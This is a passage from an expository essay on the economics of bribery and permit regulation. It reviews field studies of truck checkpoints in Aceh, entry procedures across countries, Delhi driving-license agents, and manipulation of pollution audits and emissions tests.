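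which is largest when p₁ = (100 − p₂)/2. The other official follows the same rule, so each charges a third of 100, or about 33. Applicants pay 67 in total, 33 of them go ahead, and the officials collect 2,222 between them. With n officials, each charges 100/(n + 1). Nine officials charge 10 each, serve 10 applicants and collect 900 altogether.

If several offices can each issue the complete permit, competition between them pushes the bribe toward zero, or at least toward the lowest amount that makes up for the risk of punishment. If one office charges 50, another can take all its applicants by charging 49.

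| Who sells the permits | Total price | Applicants served | Bribes collected | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinated seller | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| Two independent sellers, both needed | 67 | 33 | 2,222 | 556 |
| Nine independent sellers, all needed | 90 | 10 | 900 | 50 |
| Rival sellers of the same permit | Near 0 | Nearly 100 | Near 0 | Nearly 5,000 |

(The applicants' gain is what the permits are worth to the people who get them, minus what they pay.)

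Independent sellers charge more because each ignores what his price does to the others' income. Suppose the two officials agree to charge 25 each. They serve 50 applicants and collect 1,250 each. If one instead charges 37.5, his income rises to 1,406, while the other's drops to 938. Both have this incentive, so they end up charging 33 and earning 1,111 each, less than under the agreement.

Economists call the excess in the total price double marginalization. Joseph Spengler described it in 1950 for private companies, such as a manufacturer and a dealer who each add a monopoly markup. Augustin Cournot had worked out much the same arithmetic in 1838 for copper and zinc, both of which brass makers need.

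### Concessions sold at a single desk

Shleifer and Vishny gave the Soviet Union and the Philippines under Ferdinand Marcos as examples of coordinated selling. A businessman there knew whom to pay and how much, and the officials who shared the money did not come back for more. This took discipline, since any official could gain by adding his own charge. In the Soviet Union, the Communist Party and the secret police could punish those who did.

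After communism fell, a foreigner who wanted to invest in a Russian company might have to bribe the foreign investment office, an industrial ministry, the finance ministry, the local government, the central bank and the state property agency, each of which set its own price. Shleifer and Vishny contrasted this with getting an American passport, where an applicant who is asked for a bribe at one office can go to another.

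A single desk charges applicants less in total than nine separate offices, but it is still corrupt. In the example, it charges 50 for something that should be free and keeps out half the people who would benefit. It also collects nearly three times as much as the nine offices combined, so total bribe income is a poor measure of harm. The larger income also gives people more reason to spend money competing for control of the desk.

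These cases illustrate the argument but don't test it. Russia changed in many ways at once after 1991, so bribes could have risen for other reasons. A better test needs the number of sellers to change while other conditions stay roughly the same.

### Truck drivers' payments in Aceh

Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, carried out such a test by studying bribes on two truck routes between the Indonesian province of Aceh and Medan, the capital of neighboring North Sumatra. From November 2005 to July 2006, local surveyors rode along on 304 trips and recorded over 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station staff. These payments averaged about $40 per trip, or 13 percent of the trip's cost, which was more than the driver and his assistant earned.

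Direct observation mattered because drivers' own accounts were unreliable. Drivers interviewed after their trips reported more than twice as much in bribes as surveyors saw on other trips around the same time. Each driver received a fixed sum for expenses and kept what was left, so he had reason to exaggerate bribes to his employer but pay as little as possible on the road. The sample was not fully random, since surveyors could ride only with firms that agreed.

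At a typical checkpoint, the driver paid between $0.55 and $1.10, in cash or cigarettes. Officers mentioned a specific violation in only 21 of 5,387 such payments, so these were mostly extortive bribes, much like tolls. Weigh station staff took both extortive bribes and bribes to overlook violations. About 84 percent of trucks were over the legal limit by more than 5 percent, but staff ticketed only 3 percent of these and took bribes from the rest. They also took bribes from two-thirds of the trucks that weren't overweight.

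A little over a third of the $40 went to checkpoints. Most of the rest went to weigh stations and to the soldiers and police who ran armed convoys, and a smaller amount went to criminal groups that sold protection.

### What happened when the soldiers left

A peace agreement in August 2005 ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh. By January 2006 the government had withdrawn 31,690 of the 55,480 soldiers and police stationed there. On the road from Meulaboh, on the west coast, the average number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 31 in the first two months of the study to 2.5 in the last two. The same road continues through North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody and the number of checkpoints stayed at about 12. Olken and Barron could therefore see how officers in North Sumatra responded when drivers had fewer people to pay in Aceh.

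Officers at the remaining checkpoints raised their prices. Olken and Barron measured the response as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in the average bribe when the number of checkpoints on the route rises by 1 percent. The elasticity would be 0 if officers ignored the other checkpoints, and −1 if a central authority set the price for the whole road, because the remaining checkpoints would then make up all the income lost from those removed. If officers set their prices independently, it should fall between 0 and −1.

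The 2009 article's introduction gives a range of −0.54 to −0.81, but the estimates in its results run from −0.545 to −0.788. The −0.81 seems to be left over from the 2007 working paper of the same title, in which Olken and Barron got −0.808 from one calculation using both roads. The figure for that calculation in the 2009 article is −0.701.

Olken and Barron also became more cautious between the two versions. They concluded in 2007 that officers set prices independently. In 2009 they wrote that the North Sumatra figures could not settle this, because most of their estimates were statistically compatible with −1, although all of them ruled out 0.

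The linear example shows why independent pricing and central control are hard to tell apart. If n independent officers each charge 100/(n + 1), the elasticity of each officer's charge with respect to n is −n/(n + 1). With 40 checkpoints that is about −0.98, almost the same as the −1 under central control.

Better evidence of independent pricing comes from within Aceh, where the army and police both had district commands. Olken and Barron's main estimates imply that when a district had 10 percent fewer checkpoints, drivers paid about 6 to 7 percent less to cross it, relative to the rest of the trip. If a commander had set the total price of crossing his district, that price wouldn't have changed when he lost checkpoints.

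The higher prices undid much of the benefit of the withdrawal. Drivers interviewed before the withdrawal reported stopping at an average of 90 checkpoints. Afterward the average was 18, or 80 percent fewer. With an elasticity of −0.55, the payment at each remaining checkpoint would be about 2.4 times as high as before, so total payments at checkpoints would fall by only 51 percent. The figure of 90 is rough because drivers usually couldn't remember exactly how many checkpoints they had passed.

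The model explains the direction in which bribes changed better than it explains their size. Forty officers setting bribes independently, as in the linear example, would drive away almost all the traffic, but the trucks kept coming and the bribes stayed small. Olken and Barron suggest that officers may have kept bribes low because very high ones could provoke a political backlash that closed the checkpoints. They call the officers' apparently weak bargaining power a puzzle.

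If demand for trucking hardly depends on bribes, most of the gain from removing checkpoints is a transfer from officials to truckers. In the working paper, Olken and Barron estimated that the withdrawal cut officials' income by about $1.58 million a year, while the gain from additional trips was only about $28,000. To estimate that gain, they used an estimate of how diesel sales in Pakistan respond to price, because they had no direct measure of how Indonesian truckers respond to bribes.

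### Who paid more

On the Meulaboh road, bribes were 16 percent higher at the end of a trip than at the beginning. Olken and Barron compared the same checkpoints on trips in opposite directions, so the difference doesn't arise simply because some officers always charge more. Hold-up would produce this pattern, because a driver near his destination has fewer bribes left to pay and so more to gain from getting through. Suppose the cargo is worth 100 on arrival, and each of two officers takes a fifth of what the driver still stands to gain. The second officer gets 20, and the first gets 16, which is a fifth of the 80 the driver will have left after paying the second.

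Bribes on the other road, from Banda Aceh, showed no clear pattern. Trucks on that road could stop at cities along the way, so officers may not have known how far a truck still had to go.

Officers also charged more when they were in a stronger position. Payments were about 17 percent higher when an officer had a visible gun, and about 5 percent higher for each additional officer at the checkpoint. Guns at the next checkpoint made no difference, which suggests that drivers were not simply paying for protection on a dangerous stretch of road. Trucks carrying valuable goods also paid more, and trucks over about 12 years old paid less.

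Staff at the Gebang weigh station offered two price plans to trucks heading for Banda Aceh. A driver could pay about Rp 170,000 on arrival, plus Rp 11,000 for each ton beyond the first 10 tons of excess weight. Or he could buy a coupon from a criminal organization for Rp 150,000 before leaving Medan and then pay the station a flat Rp 50,000. For a truck 20 tons overweight, the coupon cut the total from Rp 280,000 to Rp 200,000.

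Drivers with the coupon paid nothing more for carrying extra weight, but the public still paid for the damage to the roads. The standard engineering estimate is that road damage rises with the fourth power of a truck's weight, so a truck that is 50 percent heavier does about five times as much damage.

### New toll-takers and rival offices

The linear example takes the number of approvers as given, but the chance to collect bribes attracts more of them. Suppose a checkpoint costs 25 a day to run. With nine checkpoints, each earns 100 a day, so others open until there are 19. Each then charges 5, so drivers pay 95 in total and only 5 trucks a day make the trip. Each checkpoint takes in 25 a day, which covers its costs but leaves the officials no profit.

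This didn't happen on the Meulaboh road during the study. The number of checkpoints barely changed in North Sumatra, and it fell further in Aceh after Olken and Barron's early results became front-page news there in April 2006. But eight months is a short time for new toll-takers to appear, and the police shut down at least one checkpoint after the publicity.

Rival sellers can keep bribes low only if applicants can easily reach them. *Corruption and firm behavior* (Sequeira and Djankov, 2014) compares the ports of Maputo, in Mozambique, and Durban, in South Africa, which both serve firms in northeastern South Africa. It uses direct observations of bribes for 1,300 import shipments and a survey of 120 South African firms. Officials took bribes on 53 percent of the shipments in Maputo and 34 percent in Durban, and the average bribe was almost three times as high in Maputo.

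Firms importing goods that were more exposed to extortive bribes in Maputo were willing to send them an average of 319 kilometers farther to avoid the port. Maputo's officials were losing business, yet Sequeira and Djankov found no evidence that the officials adjusted their bribes to a firm's distance from the port. In the most extreme case, the detour could cost three times as much as the bribe. Firms said they would rather pay more for transport than face an unpredictable bribe. The simple model leaves out the cost of this unpredictability because it assumes that applicants know the total price in advance.

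In principle, a firm that can move its whole operation also limits what officials can charge. Suppose officials in another province would take 20 and the move would cost the firm 15. Officials in its present province will then lose the firm if they ask for more than 35. A firm that can't sell its land or move its machines doesn't have this protection.

### When approval becomes too cheap

Competition among officials does harm when applicants are buying something the rules forbid. In Maputo, Mozambican importers could often bribe customs officials to avoid tariffs, for as little as 0.2 percent of the duty. Across the shipments Sequeira and Djankov observed, the lost revenue was equivalent to a cut of 5 percentage points in the average tariff rate. These importers had no other port to use, so competition between ports doesn't explain the low bribes. But rival customs officers selling the same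 evasion could push such a bribe even lower and leave the treasury without any of the duty.

The same applies to safety approvals. Suppose Q = 100 − P describes demand for permits from people whose projects are too dangerous to approve. Corrupt offices competing to issue the permit would approve almost all 100 projects for very small bribes, while a single corrupt office would approve 50. If nine corrupt offices each had to consent, only 10 projects would be approved, and if one of the nine were honest, none would be.

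Whether to have approvers in series or in competition therefore depends on which kind of bribe is the greater danger. Suppose each of three offices independently has a 20 percent chance of being corrupt, and that corrupt offices both extort money from safe applicants and sell approvals to dangerous ones. If all three must consent, a dangerous project is approved less than 1 percent of the time, but a safe applicant faces at least one demand for a bribe 49 percent of the time. If any one of them can approve the project, a safe applicant fails to find an honest office less than 1 percent of the time, but a dangerous applicant can find a corrupt one 49 percent of the time.

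These figures depend on the offices being independent. If one boss controls all three, or their staff share bribes, adding approvers does much less to stop dangerous projects.

### Merging the desks

Corrupt officials can act as a single approver by setting their prices together. In a pilot survey on the road between Jakarta and Bandung, Olken and Barron found that truck drivers mostly made regular monthly payments to police and criminal groups and paid relatively little at checkpoints, possibly because the officials had coordinated to avoid driving away traffic. Olken and Barron warn that where officials coordinate, removing corrupt leaders could raise bribes if their subordinates stay and start setting prices separately. In the linear example with two officials, the total price would rise from 50 to 67.

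Governments try to merge desks lawfully through one-stop shops, where an applicant can get all the permits for a project at one counter. If the counter only forwards the forms and each office still decides, there are as many potential bribe-takers as before. If the counter makes the decision, nine sellers become one, and the total bribe in the example falls from 90 to 50. Lowering it further takes honest staff, effective supervision or several counters that applicants can choose between. Giving one counter the whole decision also removes the separate checks, so someone with a dangerous project needs to bribe only one official.

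## Counting procedures across countries, from 2002

Merging approval desks may save applicants money, but it doesn't show whether the public needed the approvals. In 2002 four economists tried to find out by counting the official steps needed to start a company in 85 countries. The World Bank used the same method for an annual report, which it ended in 2021 after a scandal over altered data.

### Protection, capture or tolls

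In *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues compared three explanations for why governments require new firms to get permits. One, which they trace to the economist Arthur Pigou, is that regulation protects the public where markets fail. For example, customers can't easily tell whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean, and a factory's smoke harms its neighbors. If this explanation is right, countries that screen new firms more should have better products and less pollution.

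George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. Established firms are better informed and organized than their many customers, so they usually get the rules they want. Permits then keep out rivals, as licenses did for some of India's large business houses. If he is right, countries that require more procedures should have weaker competition.

In the tollbooth account, officials and politicians keep permits because they can charge for them in bribes, votes or campaign contributions. Shleifer and Vishny suggested in 1993 that this was probably an important reason why many permits exist. If so, countries that require more procedures should have more corruption, and the industry may be worse off along with everyone else.

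A single permit can have all three effects. A fire inspection, for example, may prevent fires, cost a new hotel more than the established one next door, and give the inspector a chance to ask for a bribe. Comparing countries can at best show which effect is strongest overall.

### How they counted

Hernando de Soto had already studied the cost of registering a business in Peru. Djankov and colleagues collected data for 1999 from official documents, government agencies and local law firms. To compare countries, they asked what each required of the same imaginary company, which was domestically owned, rented premises in the largest city, employed 5 to 50 people and did no foreign trade.

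A step counted as a procedure if the law required it and the founder had to deal with an outsider, such as an office, a notary or a bank. A founder in Bulgaria got the registration certificate at one office and paid for it at a bank, which counted as two procedures. Djankov and colleagues estimated the total time from official processing times and let steps run in parallel where possible. They assumed that nobody caused delays or took bribes, so their figures show the minimum time a founder would need.

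| Country | Procedures | Business days | Official cost, % of GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| New Zealand | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| India | 10 | 77 | 58 |
| France | 15 | 53 | 14 |
| Italy | 16 | 62 | 20 |
| Mozambique | 19 | 149 | 111 |
| Dominican Republic | 21 | 80 | 463 |
| Average of the sample | 10.5 | 47 | 47 |

A founder in New Zealand could do nearly everything online. A founder in France had to prove he had no criminal record, get a certificate of marital status from city hall, and publish a notice in an approved journal, among other things. The richest quarter of countries averaged about 7 procedures and the rest about 12.

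The fees don't distinguish between the three accounts. A government that screens firms carefully may keep the fee low by paying for the screening out of general taxes. A corrupt official who has to hand the fee to the treasury would also want it low, because applicants would then have more left to pay him.

### What went with more procedures

Countries with more procedures had more corruption, as measured by Transparency International's 1999 index, which runs from 1 (most corrupt) to 10. The estimates imply that a country with half as many procedures as another scored about 1.3 points better at the same income per person. In the poorer half of the sample the difference was only about 0.5 points, and the official time had no clear link with corruption. The lack of a link is evidence against the tollbooth account, in which delay is one of the official's main threats, but it is weak evidence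 because the official time excludes deliberate delay.

Djankov and colleagues found no sign that the extra procedures protected anyone. Among countries with similar incomes, those with more procedures had no less water pollution and no fewer deaths from accidental poisoning. They had more deaths from intestinal infections and fewer firms with ISO 9000 certificates, which the study used to measure product quality. The evidence also gave little support to Stigler's theory. Survey respondents reported weaker competition in countries with more procedures, but after adjusting for income, the difference could have been due to chance.

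Countries that required more procedures also had larger unofficial economies. At the same income level, countries with twice as many procedures had unofficial employment that was higher by about 10 percent of the official labor force. Unregistered firms avoid nearly all the checks, so a government that requires more procedures of founders may end up checking fewer firms.

The pollution result doesn't show whether discharge permits work. Djankov and colleagues had exempted their imaginary company from industry-specific environmental rules, and the average was only 0.14 environmental procedures per country, or about one for every seven countries. There is no reason to expect so low a count to predict cleaner water. The other measures are also rough. ISO 9000 certificates are voluntary and concern how a firm manages quality, and the figures for deaths are averages for 1981 to 1994, years before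 the procedures were counted.

The count also ignores what each step checks. Over half of the procedures fell into a category called "screening", which covered everything that did not concern tax, labor, safety or the environment. It included registering the company, certifying that the founder was competent, joining a chamber of commerce and, in some places, getting a permit to play music in public, regardless of the type of business. If one country requires a single thorough inspection and another requires five rubber stamps, the second appears to regulate five times as heavily.

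### Why the two go together

The link between procedures and corruption has at least three possible explanations. Officials may add procedures in order to collect bribes. Governments may add them for good reasons but unintentionally give officials a chance to collect bribes, as in Banerjee's model of a well-meaning government with selfish officials. Or something else, such as poverty or weak courts, may cause both the procedures and the corruption.

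Abolishing some procedures should reduce corruption if procedures create the opportunity for bribes, but if corrupt officials create the procedures, they can replace any that are abolished.

To address these objections, Djankov and colleagues compared countries with similar incomes. They also allowed for press freedom and access to the courts, in case governments used permits because they had no better way of policing firms. Even then, countries with more procedures did not have better outcomes. The link with corruption was also stronger in rich countries than in poor ones. It should have been stronger in poor countries if they had copied sensible rules from rich ones and then failed to enforce them honestly.

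Djankov and colleagues put more weight on which governments required the most procedures. On five of six political measures, governments that answer to the public required fewer, although they should require more if procedures protect the public. The estimates imply that, at the same income, the most autocratic countries had about 70 percent more procedures than the least autocratic.

A country's legal tradition predicted the number of procedures much better than its politics. Countries whose commercial law came from France or Germany had about twice as many procedures as those with English law. Legal tradition and income together accounted for 63 percent of the variation, while no political measure combined with income accounted for more than 34 percent. Many governments inherited their legal tradition, so today's officials can't have invented all the procedures for their own benefit, though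 they may keep them for that reason. Djankov and colleagues concede that this result does not favor one account over another.

I would therefore separate two conclusions.

 The study is good evidence that much start-up paperwork has no visible public benefit, but weaker evidence that officials designed it to collect bribes.

### Doing Business, 2003 to 2021

The World Bank extended the counting to construction permits, taxes, trade and other areas in its annual *Doing Business* report and ranked countries on the results. By 2015 the report covered 189 countries and relied mainly on lawyers, judges and notaries, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015).

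Governments benefited from a good rank, so they had a reason to pressure the people who calculated it. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Doing business in a deals world*, mention a controversy that led the Bank to order an outside audit of Chile's ranking in 2018. In June 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and management paused the next edition.

The law firm WilmerHale found irregularities in the *Doing Business* data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to Norvan Reports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. Senior Bank officials had pressed staff to change the data, most visibly to raise China's rank, as Mint's *Ease of doing business* reports. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) adds that national governments had put pressure on those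 officials. The Bank ended the report in September 2021.

### Deals instead of rules

Even with honest data, *Doing Business* measured what the law required, which can differ greatly from what happens to a firm. In an example from the 2002 study, starting a company in Georgia officially took 69 business days and cost $375, but a founder could pay an advisory firm $610 to finish everything in three days. Djankov and colleagues used the official figures because they wanted to compare the rules.

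In *Deals versus Rules*, Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010) argue that firms in Africa often face "deals" instead of rules, meaning that a firm's treatment depends on what it pays or whom it knows. The published version opens with a remark by Óscar Benavides, a president of Peru in the 1930s: "For my friends, anything; for my enemies, the law." The paper uses surveys of firms, in which treatment varied more among firms in the same country than average treatment varied between countries.

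In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) compared the legal times in *Doing Business* with the times firms reported across developing countries, and found that waiting times varied widely under the same formal rules. Some of that variation may not reflect corruption, since one firm's building can be harder to assess than another's. But Freund and colleagues found that firms asked for bribes waited longer than similar firms.

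The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, Business Ready (B-READY), surveys firms as well as experts. Its first edition covered 50 economies in 2024. The latest, World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), covers 101 and draws on almost 5,000 experts and 58,000 firms. It scores the rules, the public services that support them, and how well both work in practice. Macedonia2025's *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* reports that the average score for practice was 10 percent lower than the score for rules. The two scores measure different things, so the gap is not a measure of how many rules officials ignore. The Bank plans to cover 164 economies in an edition published by the end of 2026.

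### What cutting steps can achieve

Suppose the law allows officials 60 days to issue a permit. A firm with friends in the office gets it in 10 days, most firms get it in 50, and a firm that has refused to pay a bribe waits 200. If the government cuts the legal limit to 30 days, the country scores better on any measure based on that limit. But the favored firm still waits 10 days, and the firm that refused to pay may still wait 200, because the official was already ignoring the limit.

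Abolishing the permit does more, since officials can no longer charge for it. But the saving may be smaller than it looks if other offices must also approve the project, because they can raise their own charges, as officers at the remaining checkpoints did in Aceh.

Kar and colleagues point to another assumption behind the debate over *Doing Business*, that officials actually check applicants before approving them. If they don't, neither abolishing the step nor making the rules stricter changes how well the public is protected. If they do, abolishing the step can let dangerous projects through. A reformer can't tell these cases apart by counting steps, and has to find out what the office does with applications.

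Hallward-Driemeier and colleagues found that firms reported more consistent treatment where institutions were more capable and governance was better. A government can check how consistently firms are treated by asking them how long they waited and comparing the slowest tenth with the rest. If the average wait falls but the slowest firms wait as long as before, officials can probably still hold up the applicants they choose.

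## What bought approvals let through: field studies from 2007

Researchers can check whether an office screens its applicants by following some of them through the process and then testing them independently. Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues did this in *Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (2006) with 822 men seeking driving licenses in Delhi. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private firms, funded and ran the experiment in 2004 and 2005.

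### Bonuses, lessons and a surprise test

An applicant in Delhi first had to get a learner's license, which required proof of age and residence, a medical certificate and a written test on road rules. At least 30 days later, he could take a road test for the permanent license. If he failed, he had to wait a week before trying again. The official fees came to Rs 450.

The researchers randomly assigned the men to three groups. They offered each man in the bonus group Rs 2,000 (about a third of a month's pay for those with jobs) if he got his permanent license within 31 days of his learner's license. They offered the lesson group up to 15 free half-hour driving lessons, and they offered the comparison group neither.

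Men who returned with a license then took a surprise driving test. The test began with basic questions, such as which pedal was the brake, and anyone who couldn't answer them failed without driving. The examiners didn't know which group each man was in.

| | Comparison | Bonus | Lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got a permanent license | 37% | 65% | 45% |
| Days between the two licenses | 48 | 30 | 53 |
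| License holders who hired an agent | 78% | 78% | 59% |
| License holders who failed the basic questions | 61% | 69% | 11% |

(Apart from the use of agents, the figures for the bonus and lesson groups adjust for differences between the groups.)

Men in the bonus group, who wanted a license quickly, got one more often than the comparison group and about 18 days sooner. More practice doesn't explain this, since 77 percent of the license holders in the bonus group said nobody had taught them to drive, compared with 49 percent in the comparison group. The lessons clearly taught people to drive, but among men who tried to get a license, the lesson group succeeded only 5 percentage points more often than the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance.

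The researchers lost track of about 13 percent of the comparison group and 4 percent of the bonus group. They recalculated the results as if none of the missing men in the bonus group had a license and 65 percent of those missing from the comparison group did. The bonus group still had a higher share of men with licenses.

These figures come from the working paper. *Obtaining a Driver's License in India*, the version published in 2007, reports that the bonus and lesson groups were both more likely to get licenses than the comparison group. It still finds that the bonus group more often got licenses without knowing how to drive.

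### What the agents sold

More than 70 percent of the license holders had hired an agent, a private middleman who guides applicants through the process. Agents were illegal, but 86 percent of the license holders said at least one had approached them. Only seven men reported paying a bribe directly to an official.

In the comparison group, 94 percent of license holders who didn't hire an agent took the official road test, compared with 12 percent of those who hired one. The agents' clients were 38 percentage points more likely to fail the independent test, so good driving doesn't explain why they skipped the official one. Quartz's *Indians bribe their way through driving tests*, which seems to use the published article's figures, gives the share of agents' clients who took the official test as 23 percent.

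Agents did some useful work. Their clients spent about two hours less at the transport office and dealt with about four officials instead of eight. About 30 percent of the men who switched to an agent partway through said they had found the process confusing. But at the men's average wage of Rs 40 an hour, two hours were worth only Rs 80, while Bertrand and colleagues put the cost of hiring an agent at about Rs 600. Most of that money must have paid for something else, most likely being able to skip the test.

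Bertrand and colleagues estimated that learning to drive took about 20 hours, worth Rs 800, plus Rs 1,000 in fees. A man who cared only about getting the license would therefore save about Rs 1,200 by hiring an agent instead.

The agents' clients skipped the one step that protected other people, which is hard to reconcile with the efficient-grease argument that bribes only save time. In Lui's queue, people in a hurry also pay more for speed, but the bonus group, who were in a hurry, spent an average of only Rs 16 more than the comparison group, a difference that could be due to chance. Men in the bonus group were more likely to hire an agent at the start, while many in the comparison group hired one only after trying on their own.

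### Why officials would fail good drivers

An official can sell bad drivers a way around the test, but good drivers have no reason to pay unless they might fail it too. Suppose each attempt costs an applicant 500 in travel, lost work and waiting, and an agent charges 650. If officials pass every good driver, a good driver spends 500 and doesn't need the agent. If officials fail a third of applicants regardless of skill, he needs one and a half attempts on average, which cost him 750, so he hires the agent. Bad drivers also have no reason to learn, because driving better wouldn't improve their chances.

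To see whether officials were doing this, Bertrand and colleagues looked at men who had started without an agent and taken the official test. The share who passed on the first try and never turned to an agent was 65 percent in the comparison group, 67 percent in the bonus group and 68 percent in the lesson group. Yet 35 percent of these men in the comparison group failed the independent test, compared with 12 percent in the lesson group. Across the whole experiment, men who failed the independent test did slightly better on the official one than men who passed it.

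Officials too lazy to pay attention could also produce random results. Bertrand and colleagues think this unlikely, because an official who is already sitting in the car needs little extra effort to notice whether the applicant can drive. Their argument is plausible, but nobody saw an official deliberately fail a good driver. The researchers also did not see agents pass money to officials, though in 81 percent of later conversations with actors posing as customers, agents said they would handle the bribes.

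It is also unclear why a single official would take the trouble to fail a good driver. This sends business to the agents, which benefits every official they pay, so each official has reason to leave the testing to colleagues. The officials may have shared the money or otherwise cooperated.

Applicants may also have been easy to scare into paying an agent. Before starting, the men expected almost seven trips to the transport office, but license holders in the comparison group who didn't use an agent made about three. A man who fails once and expects four more trips may pay an agent even if he would probably pass on his second attempt.

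### Rules that agents could not get around

After the main experiment, the researchers sent six actors to 224 agents. Each actor either said he met all the requirements or described one problem, then asked whether the agent could get him a license and at what price.

| What the actor said | Agents who could help | Average final price, Rs |
|---|---|---|
| Had all the papers and could drive | (the baseline) | 1,278 |
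| Could not drive and had no time to learn | 100% | 1,341 |
| Had no proof of age | 81% | 1,607 |
| Had no proof of residence | 50% | 2,563 |
| Needed the license in under 30 days | 8% | 1,975 |
| Could not come back to the office | 5% | 1,595 |

(Prices are averages among the agents who could help.)

Every agent could get a license for a man who couldn't drive, at about the usual price. But agents charged more when a document was missing, some turned the customer away, and hardly any could get around the 30-day wait. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that this is because supervisors can later check some requirements but not others. They can see from the file what the dates were and whether there is proof of residence, but not whether the applicant drove well.

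This pattern is more likely than the Delhi percentages to hold elsewhere. The experiment paid its participants and followed only men, because every woman had dropped out of the pilot study. It did not measure accidents, and some men who failed the independent test may never have driven, or may have learned later. Quartz cites a comparison in which countries with weaker rule of law had more road deaths, but such countries may also have worse roads and hospitals.

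The total paid in bribes is therefore a poor measure of the damage. *Corruption in India* (Sukhtankar and Vaishnav, 2015) cites an estimate that Indians paid about Rs 210 billion a year in bribes for government services. A driving license bought through an agent adds about the same amount to such a total whether or not its holder can drive.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution and were supposed to report violations. An auditor who reported high emissions could therefore lose a customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher.

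Reports like these can look suspicious even before anyone measures the plants' emissions again. Suppose the limit is 100. Unless there is some special reason, about as many plants should have emissions of 101 to 105 as of 96 to 100. If auditors report 300 plants just below the limit and only 20 just above it, they have probably altered some of the readings. Showing which readings are false still requires an independent measurement.

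In a two-year experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed the audits at some plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and used back-checks, in which someone else remeasured a plant's pollution to check the auditor's report.

These changes work better together. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 500 a year from a plant and expects to keep the work for another five years if his reports are favorable. An honest but unfavorable report would cost him 2,500. Random assignment removes this loss because this year's report no longer affects who hires him next year. Central payment stops the plant from withholding this year's fee.

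But the plant can still offer the auditor 300 in cash for a false report. If back-checks cover one audit in four and an auditor caught lying loses 2,000, a false report costs him 500 on average, so he refuses. If they covered only one in ten, it would cost him 200 on average, and he would accept.

Auditors working under the new rules reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants false reports of compliance. The plants also cut their pollution. Without that, more honest reports would have done little for the public.

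The results don't show how much each change contributed. Back-checks also need an honest checker, and a plant that can bribe the first auditor may try to bribe the second. But the second auditor only checks a sample, which costs less than replacing every auditor. A plant that doesn't know whether or when a back-check will come also has little chance to arrange a bribe in advance.

The researchers promoted their findings to Indian government agencies and the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. (3ie supported the study.)

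### Smog checks in Mexico City

In Mexico City, cars that passed an emissions test could normally be driven every day, while those that failed had to stay off the streets at least one day a week. Owners who bought a pass could use their cars on the extra days, which exposed other people to the exhaust.

Nobody keeps records of such bribes, so Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, inferred them from the test results. She developed a statistical method to detect a type of cheating that requires bribing a technician.

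Test records can reveal cheating that nobody saw. If a technician tests the same clean car several times and records the results under other vehicles' license plates, an old truck, a taxi and a new sedan will have nearly identical consecutive readings. That would be very unlikely if he had tested all three.

Oliva also modeled how owners choose between cheating and retaking the test. Suppose a test costs 20, a bribe adds another 20, and a car has a chance q of passing each time. An owner who retests until the car passes spends 20/q on average, while one who bribes the technician spends 40. Bribing is therefore cheaper if q is below 50 percent. Using a more detailed model of this kind, Oliva estimated that 9.6 percent of car owners paid about US$20 to get around the rule.

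Making retests more expensive discourages owners from retesting until they get lucky, but it also pushes more of them to cheat. In the same example, if the price of a test rises to 40, retesting costs 40/q and bribing costs 60, so bribing is now cheaper for any car with less than a two-thirds chance of passing. Oliva therefore simulated higher retest costs together with an end to cheating. Emissions fell in the simulation, but at a high cost to car owners. Some of what owners save by cheating is the real cost of repairs, which has to be weighed against the cleaner air.

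The estimate depends on the model and covers only cheating that leaves traces in the test results. It is still more informative than a survey of bribes would be, because owners who bought a pass have little reason to admit it.

When a test loses its value, governments may turn to cruder rules. In 2016, after Mexico City's first air quality alert in 13 years, the authorities temporarily banned every car from the roads at least one day a week, including cars that had legitimately passed the test.

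A thesis by von Dessauer (2019) examines this choice using data on Chile's cars. It compares restrictions based on smog checks with restrictions based on a car's age, and estimates how far manipulation at the test stations undermines the checks. Suppose a city has 100 old cars, 40 clean and 60 dirty. An honest test lets only the 40 clean cars drive, but if the owners of all 60 dirty cars can buy a pass, every car stays on the road. A ban on all old cars is unfair to the owners of the 40 clean ones, but officials can easily check a car's age.

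### Favors without a bribe

Cheating on emissions tests also happens in countries where officials don't commonly take bribes. Pierce and Snyder studied tests in the United States and found a sudden drop in the number of cars with readings just past the legal limit. When one state tightened its standards, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Legitimate repairs couldn't explain this, but it is consistent with test stations using their discretion over how to run the test to help customers pass.

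Suppose 1,000 cars had readings that met the old limit but not the new one. All of them should fail under the new limit until their owners repair them, but over 500 pass as soon as it takes effect. A station may not need a bribe to pass them, because a reputation for passing cars can bring in more ordinary test fees. Gujarat's auditors had a similar incentive, since they could keep plants as customers by writing favorable reports. Catching people who take illegal payments wouldn't remove that incentive.

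### When payment destroys screening

Whether bribery destroys screening depends on how much more an unqualified applicant has to pay than a qualified one. Suppose it costs k to meet the standard, a qualified applicant pays b₁ for the approval, and an unqualified one pays b₂. Someone who cares only about getting the approval will meet the standard if

k < b₂ − b₁.

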